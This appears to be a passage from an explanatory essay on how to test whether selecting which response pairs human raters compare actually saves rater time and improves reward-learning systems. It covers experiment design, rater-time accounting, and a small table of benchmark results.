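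Agreement with people isn't enough to validate a simulated answerer either. The 63% to 69% agreement in *Direct Advantage Regression* may be close to the limit, because people in another study repeated only 68% of their own choices. But the agreement rate doesn't show whether the disagreements are random. A judge that picks the longer response whenever two are close could agree with people just as often. A query rule that selects close pairs would mostly collect answers based on length from that judge.

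### A fair test of a query rule

Developers need to try a query rule on real raters to find out whether it helps. Each rater could spend half the time on pairs the rule selects and half on random pairs from the same pool. If half the raters start with the selected pairs and the other half with the random ones, differences in speed, practice and tiredness largely cancel out. The developers then train one system on each set of answers, and new raters compare the two systems' responses to new prompts.

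Both sets should take the same amount of rater time, rather than contain the same number of answers. Suppose a random pair takes 60 seconds and a selected one takes 90, because its responses are harder to tell apart. If the rule achieves the same quality with 900 answers as random selection does with 1,200, it needs a quarter fewer answers but more rater time, 22.5 hours instead of 20. Rater time should also include time spent on skipped pairs and waiting for the software.

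Detecting a win rate of 55% instead of 50% takes roughly 800 comparisons between the two systems, but this only shows that one system is better than the other. The difference could come from a lucky training run. The collapses that Oh and colleagues observed show how much runs can vary, so developers would have to collect the answers and train the systems several times, which is the expensive part of the experiment.

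A comparable test of interactive methods is harder to arrange because an engineer who has used one method to plan the bridge already knows the problem when trying the next. Afsar and colleagues therefore recommend having different people try the methods in different orders. Raters in reward learning compare new pairs all the time, so the same rater can more easily contribute to both sides of a test.

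*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) comes part of the way by using stored human answers from Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. Its authors trained reward models on different parts of the data and tested them on a standard benchmark:

| Training data | Benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Selected 10% | 0.705 |
| Random 10% | 0.680 |
| All of it | 0.711 |

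Training a reward model on the selected tenth closed about four fifths of the accuracy gap between training on a random tenth and training on the full dataset. But raters had already answered every pair, so the selection saved only training time, and the comparison doesn't show whether raters had spent longer on the selected pairs. A more accurate reward model doesn't guarantee that a system trained with it will perform better. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) also compares selection rules by how well the trained systems perform.

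The earlier experiment with groupwise comparisons came closer to the ideal design, since real people gave the feedback and the experiment measured how well the trained systems performed. But it tested a question format rather than a selection rule.

Before paying for a full experiment, developers can time raters on a few hundred pairs chosen by the selection rule and a few hundred random pairs. If the chosen pairs take 50% longer, the rule saves rater time only if it cuts the number of answers needed by more than a third.
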